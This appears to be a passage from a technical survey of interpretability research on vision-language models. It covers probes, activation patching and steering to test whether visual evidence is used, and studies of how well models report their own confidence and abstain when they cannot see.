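Even the margin may not be entirely visual. A language model's hidden states represent text in far more detail than a list of words does, and could reflect how plausible a premise sounds in its context. The researchers say that a more capable text-only classifier would be a better control. Another control would be to train the same probe with each question paired with a clip from a different film. If accuracy hardly fell, the probe would be relying on the question's text rather than on its conflict with the clip.

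The evidence is weaker still for sound. After the same correction, the probes scored between 65.0% and 69.5%, below the word-based classifier's 71.4%.

For the eighth open model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, a probe on the second layer was right at least 99.8% of the time after the correction. The researchers attribute this to the raw output of the model's visual and audio encoders, but that output should be the same for the true and false versions of a question, because both come with the same clip. An unnoticed difference in the inputs seems a more likely cause of such a high score than nearly perfect processing of film clips by the second layer.

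In OmniVinci, the average probability that the logit lens assigned to the right answer never exceeded 0.7% at any layer, even for questions with true premises. OmniVinci answered about three-quarters of those questions correctly, so the low probabilities reflect a limit of the lens. In OLA, the same measure reached about 70%.

Nguyen and colleagues also used a probe's prediction to raise the scores of the two rejection options. Average accuracy over true and false premises rose by 15.0 percentage points, or by 9.9 when they limited the drop in accuracy on true premises to 3 points. They see this as evidence that the signal is usable. The gain does show that the probe's predictions are useful on these questions, but it is not evidence that the signal is visual, because a word-based classifier could improve the answers in the same way.

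Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more false visual premises than the other models did (72.8% and 94.0%). They also did worse than most of the others on questions with true premises, answering 40.6% and 50.2% correctly, partly because they rejected many true premises too. Google doesn't give outsiders access to Gemini's hidden states, so the researchers could study only its answers. The same limit applies to most of the leading models, so research on probes provides little evidence about them.

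### Predicting the source of an error

The studies above look for evidence after an error, whereas Vo and colleagues made their predictions before the model answered. They first dropped every knowledge question, such as where an insect in a photograph is native to, that any of their four models could answer with a white canvas in place of the image.

They then labelled each remaining case with a series of tests. A model counted as recognising the insect only if it said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones, so a model that tended to say yes to any name would not pass. If the model recognised the insect but answered wrongly, the researchers asked again with the name in the question. A correct answer then meant the model knew the fact but had not recalled it from the picture. These cases made up 13% to 21% of the total, depending on the model and the dataset.

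The researchers trained a separate probe for each step. They scored each probe by the area under its precision-recall curve, which shows what share of the probe's positive predictions are correct as it finds more of the positive cases. The score that guessing would get depends on how common positive cases are.

| What the probe predicts | Best average score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
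| Whether a recognition failure comes from a degraded image | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognising the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether it knows a fact that it failed to recall | 53.5 | 49.8 |

To get its highest score, the probe only had to detect image damage. Vo and colleagues created all the degraded images themselves, with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, while the other recognition failures came from clean photographs. They describe this part as a controlled stress test and do not claim that it covers natural problems such as an unusual viewpoint or a partly hidden object.

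The probe's lowest score matters more for identifying the cause of an error. From the hidden states, the probe could barely separate facts that the model didn't know from facts that it knew but failed to recall. A second question that named the subject separated them clearly, because it fixed the recall failures but not the errors caused by missing knowledge.

The best token position to probe also depended on what was being predicted. Recognition was easiest to predict from the last visual token, and whether the answer would be correct was easiest to predict from the last few tokens of the prompt. This makes sense if the visual tokens mostly carry what is in the picture and the end of the prompt carries what the model is about to do with it. A researcher who probes only one position could therefore conclude that information is missing when it is present at another position.

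### Readable by a probe, available to the model

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's internal states and can be extracted with the right training. The model itself can use that information only if its later layers can select it, process it in its existing form and carry it to the answer. Training a probe doesn't require any of this, so the probe can rely on a pattern that the rest of the network doesn't use.

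Timing is one obstacle. In Qwen, the evidence for colour that Veikherman and colleagues measured rose sharply near the last layers. If the colour takes shape that late, the position where the answer forms has few layers left to retrieve it. But the colour may be present earlier in a form that the logit lens can't decode, in which case the late rise would reflect the lens's limits more than the model's processing.

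Researchers can also check whether the model draws on the right part of the picture. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that in several major families of VLMs, deeper layers attend to the region with the evidence even when the answer is wrong. This makes it less likely that the errors come from attending to the wrong region. However, attention weights show only how much one position takes from another, not whether that includes a particular detail, such as the colour of a lamp.

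A probe's success is also weaker evidence than the blindsight patient GY's correct forced choices, because it involves no response by the model. That success can justify calling the model's error a use failure, but not a misreport.

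## Changing internal states to test whether the evidence is used

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on evidence that a probe can detect by changing the hidden states and letting the rest of the model run. The results make it likely that some errors occur because the model fails to use this evidence, but several of these experiments don't fully support the conclusions drawn from them.

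### How patching and steering work

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. For a banana, it would go like this:

1. Run the model on a photograph of a yellow banana and save the hidden states.
2. Recolour the banana blue, ask the same question and note the answer.
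3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer replace the hidden states at certain positions with the saved ones. The later layers then work from the altered states.
4. Compare the new answer with the one from step 2.

Every combination of layer and position needs its own run, so researchers usually test only a selection.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the effect of a patch with a restoration score. For the banana, it would be

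R = (D_patched − D_blue) / (D_yellow − D_blue)

where D is the logit of "yellow" minus the logit of "blue" in each run. Suppose D is −3 for the blue banana and 5 for the yellow one. If the patch raises D from −3 to 1, R is 0.5 and the answer flips to "yellow". If the patch raises D only to −1, R is 0.25 and the answer stays "blue". A flip rate, which counts only changed answers, would miss the second effect.

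If a patch flips the answer, the copied states contain something that later layers use and that is enough to change the answer. This may not be the colour, because the patch copies everything that differs between the two runs. A flip also doesn't show that the model normally depends on those states. To test that, researchers remove a component, for example by setting its output to zero, and see whether the answer changes. If a patch has no effect, the model may not use the information, or it may get the same information from a position that the patch didn't change.

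Steering adds a fixed direction to the hidden states instead of copying them from another run. A common choice is the average difference between two kinds of picture:

d = mean(h | recoloured objects) − mean(h | original objects)

h′ = h + α · d

Here h is a hidden state and α sets the strength of the steering. If steering improves accuracy, the direction can influence the answer. But a direction that only makes "blue" more probable would also improve accuracy on a test full of blue objects. To rule this out, researchers need to check that steering doesn't also make the model call yellow bananas "blue".

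### The blue-banana experiments

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues used both methods in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They tested ten VLMs on 493 pictures of everyday objects in unusual colours. They counted a picture as a success if the colour shown had a higher final logit than the object's usual colour. Success rates ranged from 58% to 96% across the models.

The researchers first checked whether the models encoded the colour less strongly when they failed. They measured the distance between the hidden states for each recoloured picture and those for the original. The distances were similar for successes and failures, with the average for successes between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures. In seven of the models, probes could already identify the colour a tenth of the way through the network, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.86. The probes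 were about equally confident for successes and failures.

Some of the "failures" may have been correct answers, however. InternVL2 failed on 42% of the pictures by the logit comparison, but only 16% of its answers counted as wrong in the later steering experiment, which used 293 of the same pictures. If many of its supposed failures were correct answers, probe confidence would be similar in the two groups. The two error rates are closer for LLaVA-1.5 (9% and 14%), but its probe confidence was also nearly identical in both groups.

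In the patching experiment, the researchers copied hidden states from the model's run on the original picture into its run on the recoloured picture, at a layer near the middle of the network. They used 100 pictures for each of nine models.

| Positions patched | Answers that flipped from the true to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Visual tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
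| Last token only | 0–1% |

The first row is weaker evidence than the second. If a patch replaces every hidden state at one layer, the later layers have nothing left from the blue-banana run to use, so the model must begin its answer with the same word as in the yellow-banana run, whichever layer the researchers choose. The second row shows that the later layers still take the colour from the visual tokens, and that changing those tokens is usually enough to change the answer.

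But the patch changed correct answers into wrong ones. It replaced evidence of a blue banana with evidence of a yellow one, so "blue" became "yellow". None of the 900 patched answers changed from wrong to correct. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues present this as a finding about how these layers work, but we should also expect it from the design, since both the copied evidence and the language prior favour "yellow". The experiment shows that the models use colour evidence when they answer correctly, but not that the evidence could have corrected their errors.

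In the steering experiment, the researchers tried to correct errors by adding the average difference between recoloured and original pictures to every position. They also tried a more selective method that adjusts 100 learned features of the hidden states. At the best settings, accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.1% in LLaVA-1.5, from 83.6% to 87.4% in InternVL2 and from 88.4% to 91.8% in Qwen2-VL. Across the three models, these settings corrected 31 of roughly 123 errors and made four correct answers wrong.

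Even these gains are hard to interpret. The steering direction is an average over many colours, so it can't supply the information that a particular banana is blue. It may push the model away from the usual colour, which helps when every object in the test has an unusual one. Steering also worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, the simpler method added 3.4 points at layer 3 and only 0.3 at layer 26, where the true colour typically overtakes the usual one.

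### Why the last position matters only in late layers

The model chooses its next word from the last position, so information about the colour must eventually reach that position, even though patching the last token had a near-zero effect. Lietzow and colleagues tested when this happens, using pictures from the same collection and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

They showed each model a picture such as a blue strawberry and asked either what colour the strawberry was or what colour strawberries usually are. They then copied the hidden state at the last position from one run into the other. This changed the answer, but mostly within a range of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the network. The blue-banana patches were generally made at earlier layers, where changing only the last position has little effect because later layers can still read "blue" from the visual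 tokens.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern with pictures of animals given an extra leg. Swapping the state at the last position had almost no effect in the early layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B and a much larger effect from layer 27 of 36. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched groups of tokens in three VLMs and found two routes by which visual information reaches the answer. The dominant route depended on the task and the data, so testing a single position on one task could miss the route that mattered.

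Lietzow and colleagues also removed 8 to 24 attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) from each model. When the models were asked for an object's usual colour, removing these heads changed 68% to 96% of the answers from that colour to the one in the picture, but it changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to questions about the picture. The colour in the picture was therefore available even while the model answered from memory, and these heads kept it from determining the answer. Answering from memory was correct for questions about the usual colour, so the experiment doesn't show that the same heads cause errors about blue bananas.

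### An encoded answer that is usually "yes"

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Genpei Zhang, 2026) seems to contradict the blue-banana study. Zhang collected 200 errors from each of three VLMs on POPE's questions about whether an object is present, then used the logit lens at the last text position to check whether the correct answer was the most probable word in at least one of a range of middle layers. This was true for 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

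Zhang then patched one position at a time with the hidden state from another question that the model had answered correctly. This corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA and none of 44 in Qwen. In InternVL3, the best combination of layer and position corrected one of 50. Zhang concludes that the answer encoded in the middle layers has no causal effect on the final answer.

The two studies' results differ partly because they patched different token positions. Zhang patched the first token, the last visual token and the last text token. The first token can't attend to later tokens, so its hidden state contains nothing about the picture, and swapping it could not have changed the answer. The last visual token represents only one patch of the image. The blue-banana study found large effects only when it replaced all the visual tokens, which Zhang did not try.

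The source of the copied states is a bigger problem. Zhang required the two questions to have opposite correct answers. Suppose a picture contains a chair and the model wrongly answers "no". The copied state then comes from a question to which the model correctly answered "no". If that state had complete control over the answer, the patched model would still answer "no", and Zhang would record no effect. Zhang set this requirement to keep the patch from transferring the correct answer from the other question, but such a transfer would have shown that the state at that layer can affect the answer, which the experiment was meant to test.

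One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception. Patching it corrected 26% of errors in one sample and 32% in another. Random noise of the same size corrected 14%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the 32%. Part of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the head, regardless of what the copied state contains.

It is also doubtful that the middle layers encoded the correct answer at all. Zhang's counts for LLaVA imply the following split:

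| LLaVA's answer | Correct answer | Errors | Middle layers favoured the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | "Yes" | 148 | 148 |
| "Yes" | "No" | 52 | 1 |

If the middle layers favoured "yes" for every picture, they would match the correct answer in 74% of these errors, almost exactly the 74.5% that Zhang reports. Zhang describes the same split for all three models, with a match in 95% to 100% of the wrong "no" answers and in fewer than 5% of the wrong "yes" answers. The detailed counts for the other two models don't quite agree, as they imply a match in 18 of Qwen's 42 wrong "yes" answers and 16 of InternVL3's 116. Even so, the middle layers favour "yes" far more readily than "no".

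Another of Zhang's experiments supports the same conclusion. Adding the logits from layer 12 to LLaVA's final logits corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers. A constant bias toward "yes" would have the same effect. Zhang does not claim that the method improves overall accuracy, and reports that applying one such correction to every question does not improve it.

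Another explanation is that LLaVA encoded the objects it wrongly denied, but mistook something else for the objects it wrongly reported. Applying the logit lens to LLaVA's correct "no" answers would help to decide between the explanations. If the middle layers favour "yes" there too, the "encoded answer" is a response bias and not evidence of what LLaVA perceived in the picture.

### Steering that works without the image

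In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to combining probes with steering. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, with two possible answers, and trained probes to read the correct answer from the hidden states. They then replaced each picture with a plain grey one of the same size and asked again.

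| Direction | Probe accuracy | Model accuracy with the picture | Model accuracy with a grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

For above and below, the first two columns look like a clear use failure, because the probe is nearly always right while the model is only a little better than chance. Steering seemed to confirm this. When Liao and colleagues amplified the above-below signal in layers 20 to 24, accuracy on above and below rose from 59% to 79%, with almost no effect on left and right.

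But steering improved accuracy by 19 points when the image was grey, almost as much as the 21 points with the actual picture. The model's accuracy before steering was the same with and without the picture. The steering had therefore amplified something that didn't come from the image. Without the grey-image control, the researchers could easily have reported that they had recovered hidden visual knowledge.

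Liao and colleagues attribute the result to a default answer of "above". The model was right on about 99% of the questions where "above" was correct and 40% of those where "below" was correct. The average of the two is 70%, the same as with a grey image. A model that always answered "above" would average 50%, so the text of the questions must give some help, perhaps because a lamp is more likely to be above a table than below it.

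In signal detection terms, 99% hits and 60% false alarms for "above" give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.1 and a criterion (c) of about −1.3. An unbiased observer with the same d′ would average about 85% correct, and steering raised the model's average to about 84%. Steering may therefore have done little more than move the criterion, so that the model made better use of clues in the question.

This also leaves the probe's 94% accuracy unexplained, because a default that is the same for every question can't help a probe separate "above" from "below". The probe may have used the objects' names, the picture or both. Training the same probe on hidden states from the grey images would show how much of its accuracy depends on the picture.

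A grey image is an unusual input, so Liao and colleagues also tried black images, noise, scrambled pictures and real photographs that belonged to other questions. The results were similar. On left-right questions, average accuracy over the two answers was 50.7% with the wrong photographs and 82.6% with the correct ones. On above-below questions, it was 68.6% with the wrong photographs and 69.8% with the correct ones. The drop on left-right questions shows that the control can detect when a model uses the picture.

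On questions about front and back, the model was right only 31% of the time with the picture, well below chance. Its accuracy was closer to chance without the picture, so it must have used visual information to be wrong so consistently. Liao and colleagues describe this as reading the evidence with the wrong sign. In Qwen3-VL-8B, which made the same kind of error, rotating the hidden states by about 180 degrees along the relevant direction raised accuracy from 21% to 77%. The same method helped some other models less, and no correction worked well for two models.

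Whether this is a failure of the model depends partly on the test. Liao and colleagues suspect a conflict between two conventions for describing depth. In another test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered questions about which object was closer to the camera. Changing "front" and "back" to "closer" and "farther" in the original test hardly helped, as we would expect if its labels follow an unusual convention. Someone should check a sample of the labels by eye. If they are sound, these errors aren't use failures in the usual sense, because the evidence does affect the answer but leads to the wrong one.

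Liao and colleagues found the same general pattern in 13 of the 14 models they tested, although some of these were near chance on front and back rather than below it. The exception was a small model that was near chance even on left and right.

### Where the evidence starts to affect the answer

Zhou and colleagues traced visual evidence through the network using 197 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited version. In one pair, an ostrich has two legs in the ordinary picture and three in the edited one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

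In about half of the errors where the model gave the usual number, a probe assigned more than 50% probability to the true number at some middle layer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 62.5%. To test whether this information affected the output, the researchers compared how far the edit in each pair moved the probe's reading toward the new number with how far it moved the model's final logits. The two changes were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23, with a slope of 0.12, but the slope rose to 0.88 in layers 24 to 35.

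In a causal version of this test, the researchers patched the last position by copying its hidden state from the three-legged picture into the two-legged run. They measured how far the logit of "3" rose relative to "2". The average shift was 0.07 at the start of layer 27, 0.23 after that layer's attention step, and 0.30 by the end of the network.

This locates where the evidence takes effect, but the effect is tiny. Copying the last position's final hidden state reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.30 is the full average effect of the edit on the logits. A shift of that size would raise the probability of "3" from 10% to only about 13% if "2" were the only alternative. The patch transferred the small influence the evidence already had, without restoring the influence it should have had.

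In *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Zhaoning Zhang studied a task in which a model is shown a marked shape or point in one picture and must choose its match from four options in a second. The errors arose at different stages depending on the kind of match.

When the options included an exact copy of a marked squiggle, Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly 41% of the time, but a probe at the answer position reached 64%. Correcting for the model's preferences among the four answer letters didn't close the gap. Zhang then removed the signal the probe used, and separately made it two or four times stronger. Neither changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Other edits at the same layer and position could switch some answers, so the null result isn't explained by this part of the network being inactive. The probe could decode a correct comparison that the model didn't use, at least in that form.

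Qwen failed at an earlier stage when matching corresponding parts of different objects, such as the ears of two cats. The evidence was present in the visual tokens but never reached the position where the model forms its answer. Qwen answered 44% of these questions correctly, and a probe at the answer position did no better. Probes on the visual tokens did 16 percentage points better than the answer-position probe, although they had the advantage of being given the regions to compare.

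To see how the model compares the pictures, Zhang identified 32 attention heads that link the second picture to the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first picture lowered accuracy on the squiggles by 17 points, while the same change to other sets of heads lowered it by less than 4 points. Zhang spread the attention instead of blocking it because blocking it completely pushed about half of the hidden states outside their normal range. In the cases that stayed within that range, blocking lowered accuracy by only 3 points, so most of its apparent effect may have come from disrupting the network.

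Training only these heads raised accuracy on matching parts of objects from 43.0% to 71.2%. That is a far larger gain than steering achieved with the blue bananas, but the training used 2,000 labelled examples. Training an equal number of random heads in the same layers raised accuracy to 67.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding the right heads. Training can also teach a model to make a comparison it couldn't make before, so the gain doesn't prove that the original model had usable evidence and ignored it.

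*Seeing but Not Believing* tried to help models use the image regions that their deeper layers already attend to. The method darkens the rest of the picture and asks the model the question again. Across eight models and four tests that mostly involve reading text in images, this raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 percentage points on average and by up to 11.1. Telling the models to pay attention to the evidence had almost no effect.

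The method changes the picture, so the model has to encode it again. Darkening the background of a receipt may make the total easier to read, in which case the gain would come from better encoding. For technical reasons, the researchers also used attention from Qwen2.5-VL to decide what to darken for four of the eight models. One of those four was the LLaVA model with the largest gain, so that gain can't show that LLaVA had found the evidence itself.

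### What would establish a use failure

The strongest case for a use failure combines three results on the same errors. First, a probe should recover the correct answer from the hidden states more often than a classifier can predict it from the text alone. Second, this advantage should disappear when a grey or unrelated image replaces the picture. Finally, strengthening the visual evidence in the hidden states, or removing whatever competes with it, should correct the model's answer.

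Each result rules out a different mistake. In Liao and colleagues' above-below experiment, probing and steering both succeeded, but the model's answers didn't depend on the picture. In Zhaoning Zhang's squiggle experiment, the probe succeeded and its accuracy fell to near chance with grey images, but changing the signal had no effect on the answers. The model didn't use the squiggle evidence, which may have been in a form that only a probe could use. Only the third result shows that the model could have answered correctly from the evidence it had.

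The correction also has to be specific. An intervention that changes the answer from "yellow" to "blue" for blue bananas should not change the answer for yellow bananas. Otherwise it may only have made the model more willing to say "blue" (a criterion shift), without making it better at telling blue bananas from yellow ones (a higher d′).

No study described here meets all these conditions. Lietzow and colleagues show most clearly that visual evidence can be present without affecting an answer, and then determine the answer once certain heads are removed. But they analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly, which excludes the errors that matter most here. A direct test would be to remove the same heads when a model wrongly calls a blue banana yellow. If the model then answered "blue", but still answered "yellow" for yellow bananas, the error would be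 a use failure in a strong sense.

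## What models can report about their own perception

A driving assistant that can't make out a traffic light in fog should report that it can't. To do this, a vision-language model needs hidden states that differ between clear and foggy images, and its report of how well it sees must depend on that difference. Researchers have tested whether models can report how strong their visual evidence is, whether they have any, and whether it came from the image.

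### Answer logits as a readout of evidence

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked first at a signal that models produce without being asked about confidence. The models judged which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round. For each picture, the researchers calculated

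LD = ℓ_A − ℓ_B

where ℓ_A and ℓ_B are the logits of the two possible answers. The sign of LD gives the model's choice, and its size, |LD|, shows how strongly the model prefers that choice. If LD reflects the evidence behind the decision, four things should happen:

1. The model chooses A more often as the picture favours A more strongly.
2. LD rises steadily with the strength of the stimulus in favour of A.
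3. Among equally difficult pictures, answers with a larger |LD| are more often right.
4. As the pictures get easier, |LD| rises on right answers and falls on wrong ones, as the theory of decision confidence predicts.

The last two predictions require the evidence to vary between trials of equal difficulty. In people, noise in the nervous system causes this variation, but a VLM computes the same logits whenever it gets the same picture and question. Kumaran and colleagues therefore made many pictures at each level of difficulty and varied details that don't affect the right answer, such as the random grain of the patches or the exact position of the circles. These details still shift LD, so they can stand in for sensory noise.

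Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results matched all four predictions in all three tasks. In the contrast task, |LD| separated right from wrong answers better than the actual difference in contrast (area under the ROC curve of 0.907 versus 0.864). Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3 gave similar results. One exception was Gemma 3's |LD| on wrong answers in the contrast task, which stayed flat instead of falling. The researchers left out Gemma 4's results on the size task because it performed close to chance.

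As with people's confidence ratings, matching the predictions doesn't show that the models calculate a probability of being right. Kumaran and colleagues accept this and suggest varying the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. Qwen and Gemma 3 also matched the last two predictions when they judged which of two cities had more people, with no picture, so the pattern isn't specific to vision. In the contrast task, though, the patches were random, so only the image could have supplied the evidence.

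### Withholding an answer

The researchers then tested whether Qwen could act on this signal. They showed it the patches again with its own answer and told it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being right. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of the trials. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers.

Kumaran and colleagues call this near-optimal. That description fits which answers Qwen withheld, but not how many. The withheld answers were right 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the instruction. A well-calibrated model following that instruction would have been wrong on more than 40% of the answers it withheld. Only 7.8% of all the answers were wrong, so it could have withheld at most about a fifth of them. Qwen could tell stronger evidence from weaker, but its decisions didn't match the stated probability. The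 researchers had chosen 60% by trial and error, because other thresholds made the model keep or withhold nearly everything.

|LD| predicted these decisions somewhat better than the difficulty of the picture did (0.840 against 0.796), and it still predicted them among equally difficult pictures. Qwen may not have consulted its first impression, however, since it could look at the patches again.

### Where the pattern breaks down

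The match with theory was weaker for CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured objects. Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 judged whether two groups had the same number of objects, or whether a certain object was present, in scenes blurred to different degrees. |LD| still helped predict which answers were right, beyond what the level of blur explained. But on wrong answers |LD| never fell as the scenes became sharper, and for Qwen's counting it rose. The researchers leave open whether this counts against the theory, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, and it is unclear how that should affect the evidence.

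For Qwen, even the remaining link between |LD| and accuracy is doubtful. The model was so biased toward "yes" that the researchers analysed only questions whose right answer was yes, which made every "yes" correct. Suppose the logit of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the picture shows. Then |LD| averages 1.29 when the model answers yes and 0.53 when it answers no, so |LD| would predict right answers without containing any information about the scene. The Gemini results don't have this problem because they include questions with both answers.

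### What models say about their confidence

Users normally see a model's stated confidence, such as "I am 90% sure", and not its logits. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two on the same answers. Qwen2-VL-2B chose from four options to identify the food in each of 100 photographs, first in clean versions and then with blur, compression, poor lighting and other damage. Its stated confidence averaged 87% to 90% in every condition. The average probability of the words in its answer usually separated right from wrong answers far better than its stated confidence did.

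The model was right about 99 of the 100 clean photographs, so some of the most impressive figures rest on a single error. The moderately dark photographs provide better evidence because the model made eight errors on them. For these photographs, the area under the ROC curve was 0.92 for the word probabilities and 0.61 for the stated confidence. In the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, but the stated confidence dropped by only 3 percentage points and the word probabilities by 6. Neither measure reliably indicated which answers were right in this condition, which had the most errors, so the title's claim that the model knows when it is wrong fails there.

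Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, found the same failure in simulated fog. Five small VLMs had to identify an object inside a red box, again from four options. When visibility fell to about 2 metres, all five did no better than with a blank grey image. Four of them still gave their chosen option an average probability of 68% to 84%, and the grey image produced similar values.

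A large gap between logits can therefore come from a preference that has nothing to do with the picture. *LookBack* (2026) likewise found that confidence scores based on output probabilities can stay largely unchanged when the image is missing or replaced by a random one. The results with contrast and size are consistent with this, because the pictures in those tests nearly always contained some evidence.

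The same models could report the fog when the options allowed it. Fauzan and Surya added the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" in one separate prompt and "I don't know" in another. The table shows the results in the thickest fog.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 90% | 93% | 64% |
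| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 61% | 100% | 100% |

In these four models, abstention rose as accuracy fell. The first abstention option suggests that the picture may be unclear, but it did so for clear pictures too, so the models must have used information about visibility. That information hardly affected stated confidence in three of the models, while Qwen3-VL-4B's confidence fell to 61%. When the researchers told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low number if the image was too unclear, its average stated confidence in the thickest fog was 96%.

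Access to the information also depended on the type of question. When asked whether the boxed object was, for example, a bus, the four models almost never chose "too unclear" in the thickest fog. They answered "no" instead, apparently treating an object they couldn't see as absent. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clear pictures in the identification task, which shows why clear pictures are a necessary control.

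### Training models to state better confidence

*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a vision-language model to describe the picture and state its confidence in that description, then to reason and state its confidence in the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, so 0.9 for the description and 0.3 for the reasoning give 0.45. The separate scores should let a model report that it saw badly even if it reasoned well.

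Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether such scores depend on the model's written description of the picture. They replaced that description with a different one and measured how much the distribution of the model's confidence changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. In the original Qwen3-VL-4B, the change was at most 0.1 in about 40% of cases. After VL-Calibration, the change was that small in 82% to 90% of cases.

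A score that is supposed to rate the description should reflect the description's quality, even though the image was still available and a model might reasonably ignore a bad description when judging the picture. For the trained model, the researchers averaged the changes in the two scores, and an average of at most 0.1 means that the description's score changed by no more than 0.2. Two equally good descriptions should get the same score, but Yang and colleagues also compared correct reasoning and descriptions with flawed ones. Training weakened the 8-billion-parameter model's tendency to give the correct versions higher confidence, even though its stated confidence appeared well calibrated overall.

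Expressions of doubt had no consistent effect on confidence either. The researchers measured confidence just before phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" and again after the sentence that followed. In the original model, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. Neither model showed a general decrease, though confidence needn't fall every time because a recheck can confirm an answer.

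### Choosing a fair score

Three text-only studies show how easily a score can misrepresent a model's self-reports. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's self-reports matched its results on 90.7% of the questions. But it answered 92.7% correctly, so always saying yes would have produced more matches. It claimed to know 96.3% of the answers, and the reported rates imply that it did so for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of only 0.68.

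*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) reports M-ratios (meta-d′ divided by d′) between about 0.65 and 0.90 for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three text tasks with two possible answers. In one comparison, DeepSeek had the larger area under the type 2 ROC curve but Mistral had the higher M-ratio. The two measures ranked the models differently because DeepSeek had the easier task.

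The M-ratio doesn't suit open-ended questions, such as "What is in this picture?". Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that such questions lack the choice between two alternatives that d′ requires. If researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table, and the ratio is near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead measures the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that the confidence signal removes.

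A fair measure still depends on marking answers correctly. Cacioli's automatic scorer missed 53% of one model's right answers, mainly because it didn't recognise them inside longer sentences. After the correction, the model whose confidence had seemed most informative dropped to third of four. Picture descriptions would be at least as easy to mark wrongly.

### Videos whose outcome nobody can know

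Instead of asking for a number, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, tested whether models notice that the evidence is missing. They simulated 1,404 pairs of physics scenes. One item in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before a chaotic process such as a tumbling die has settled, or the question asks about something the video can't show. The score is

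PECS = A × max(0, R − F)

where A is accuracy on the answerable items, R is the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstains, and F is the share of answerable items on which it abstains. A model that always or never abstains scores 0.

The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.292 with an ordinary prompt. A second prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how often six of the models abstained. The d′ values, calculated from these rates, are approximate because the rates are averages over four groups of scenes.

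| Model | Unanswerable / answerable, ordinary prompt | d′ | Unanswerable / answerable, with instruction | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% / 1.5% | 2.1 | 78% / 4.3% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% / 1.5% | 1.6 | 86% / 4.9% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% / 0.6% | 1.2 | 57% / 1.4% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% / 1.1% | 1.7 | 39% / 8.9% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% / 2.8% | 1.7 | 76% / 25.6% | 1.4 |
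| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% / 9.6% | 0.9 | 46% / 12.7% | 1.0 |

The Gemini and GPT-5 results are good evidence that these models can recognise an unanswerable question but often don't say so unless prompted. When the researchers examined about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models, 87% to 99% of them described events that the video didn't show. This suggests that the models weren't just giving the kind of best guess a user may want when asking where a ball will land.

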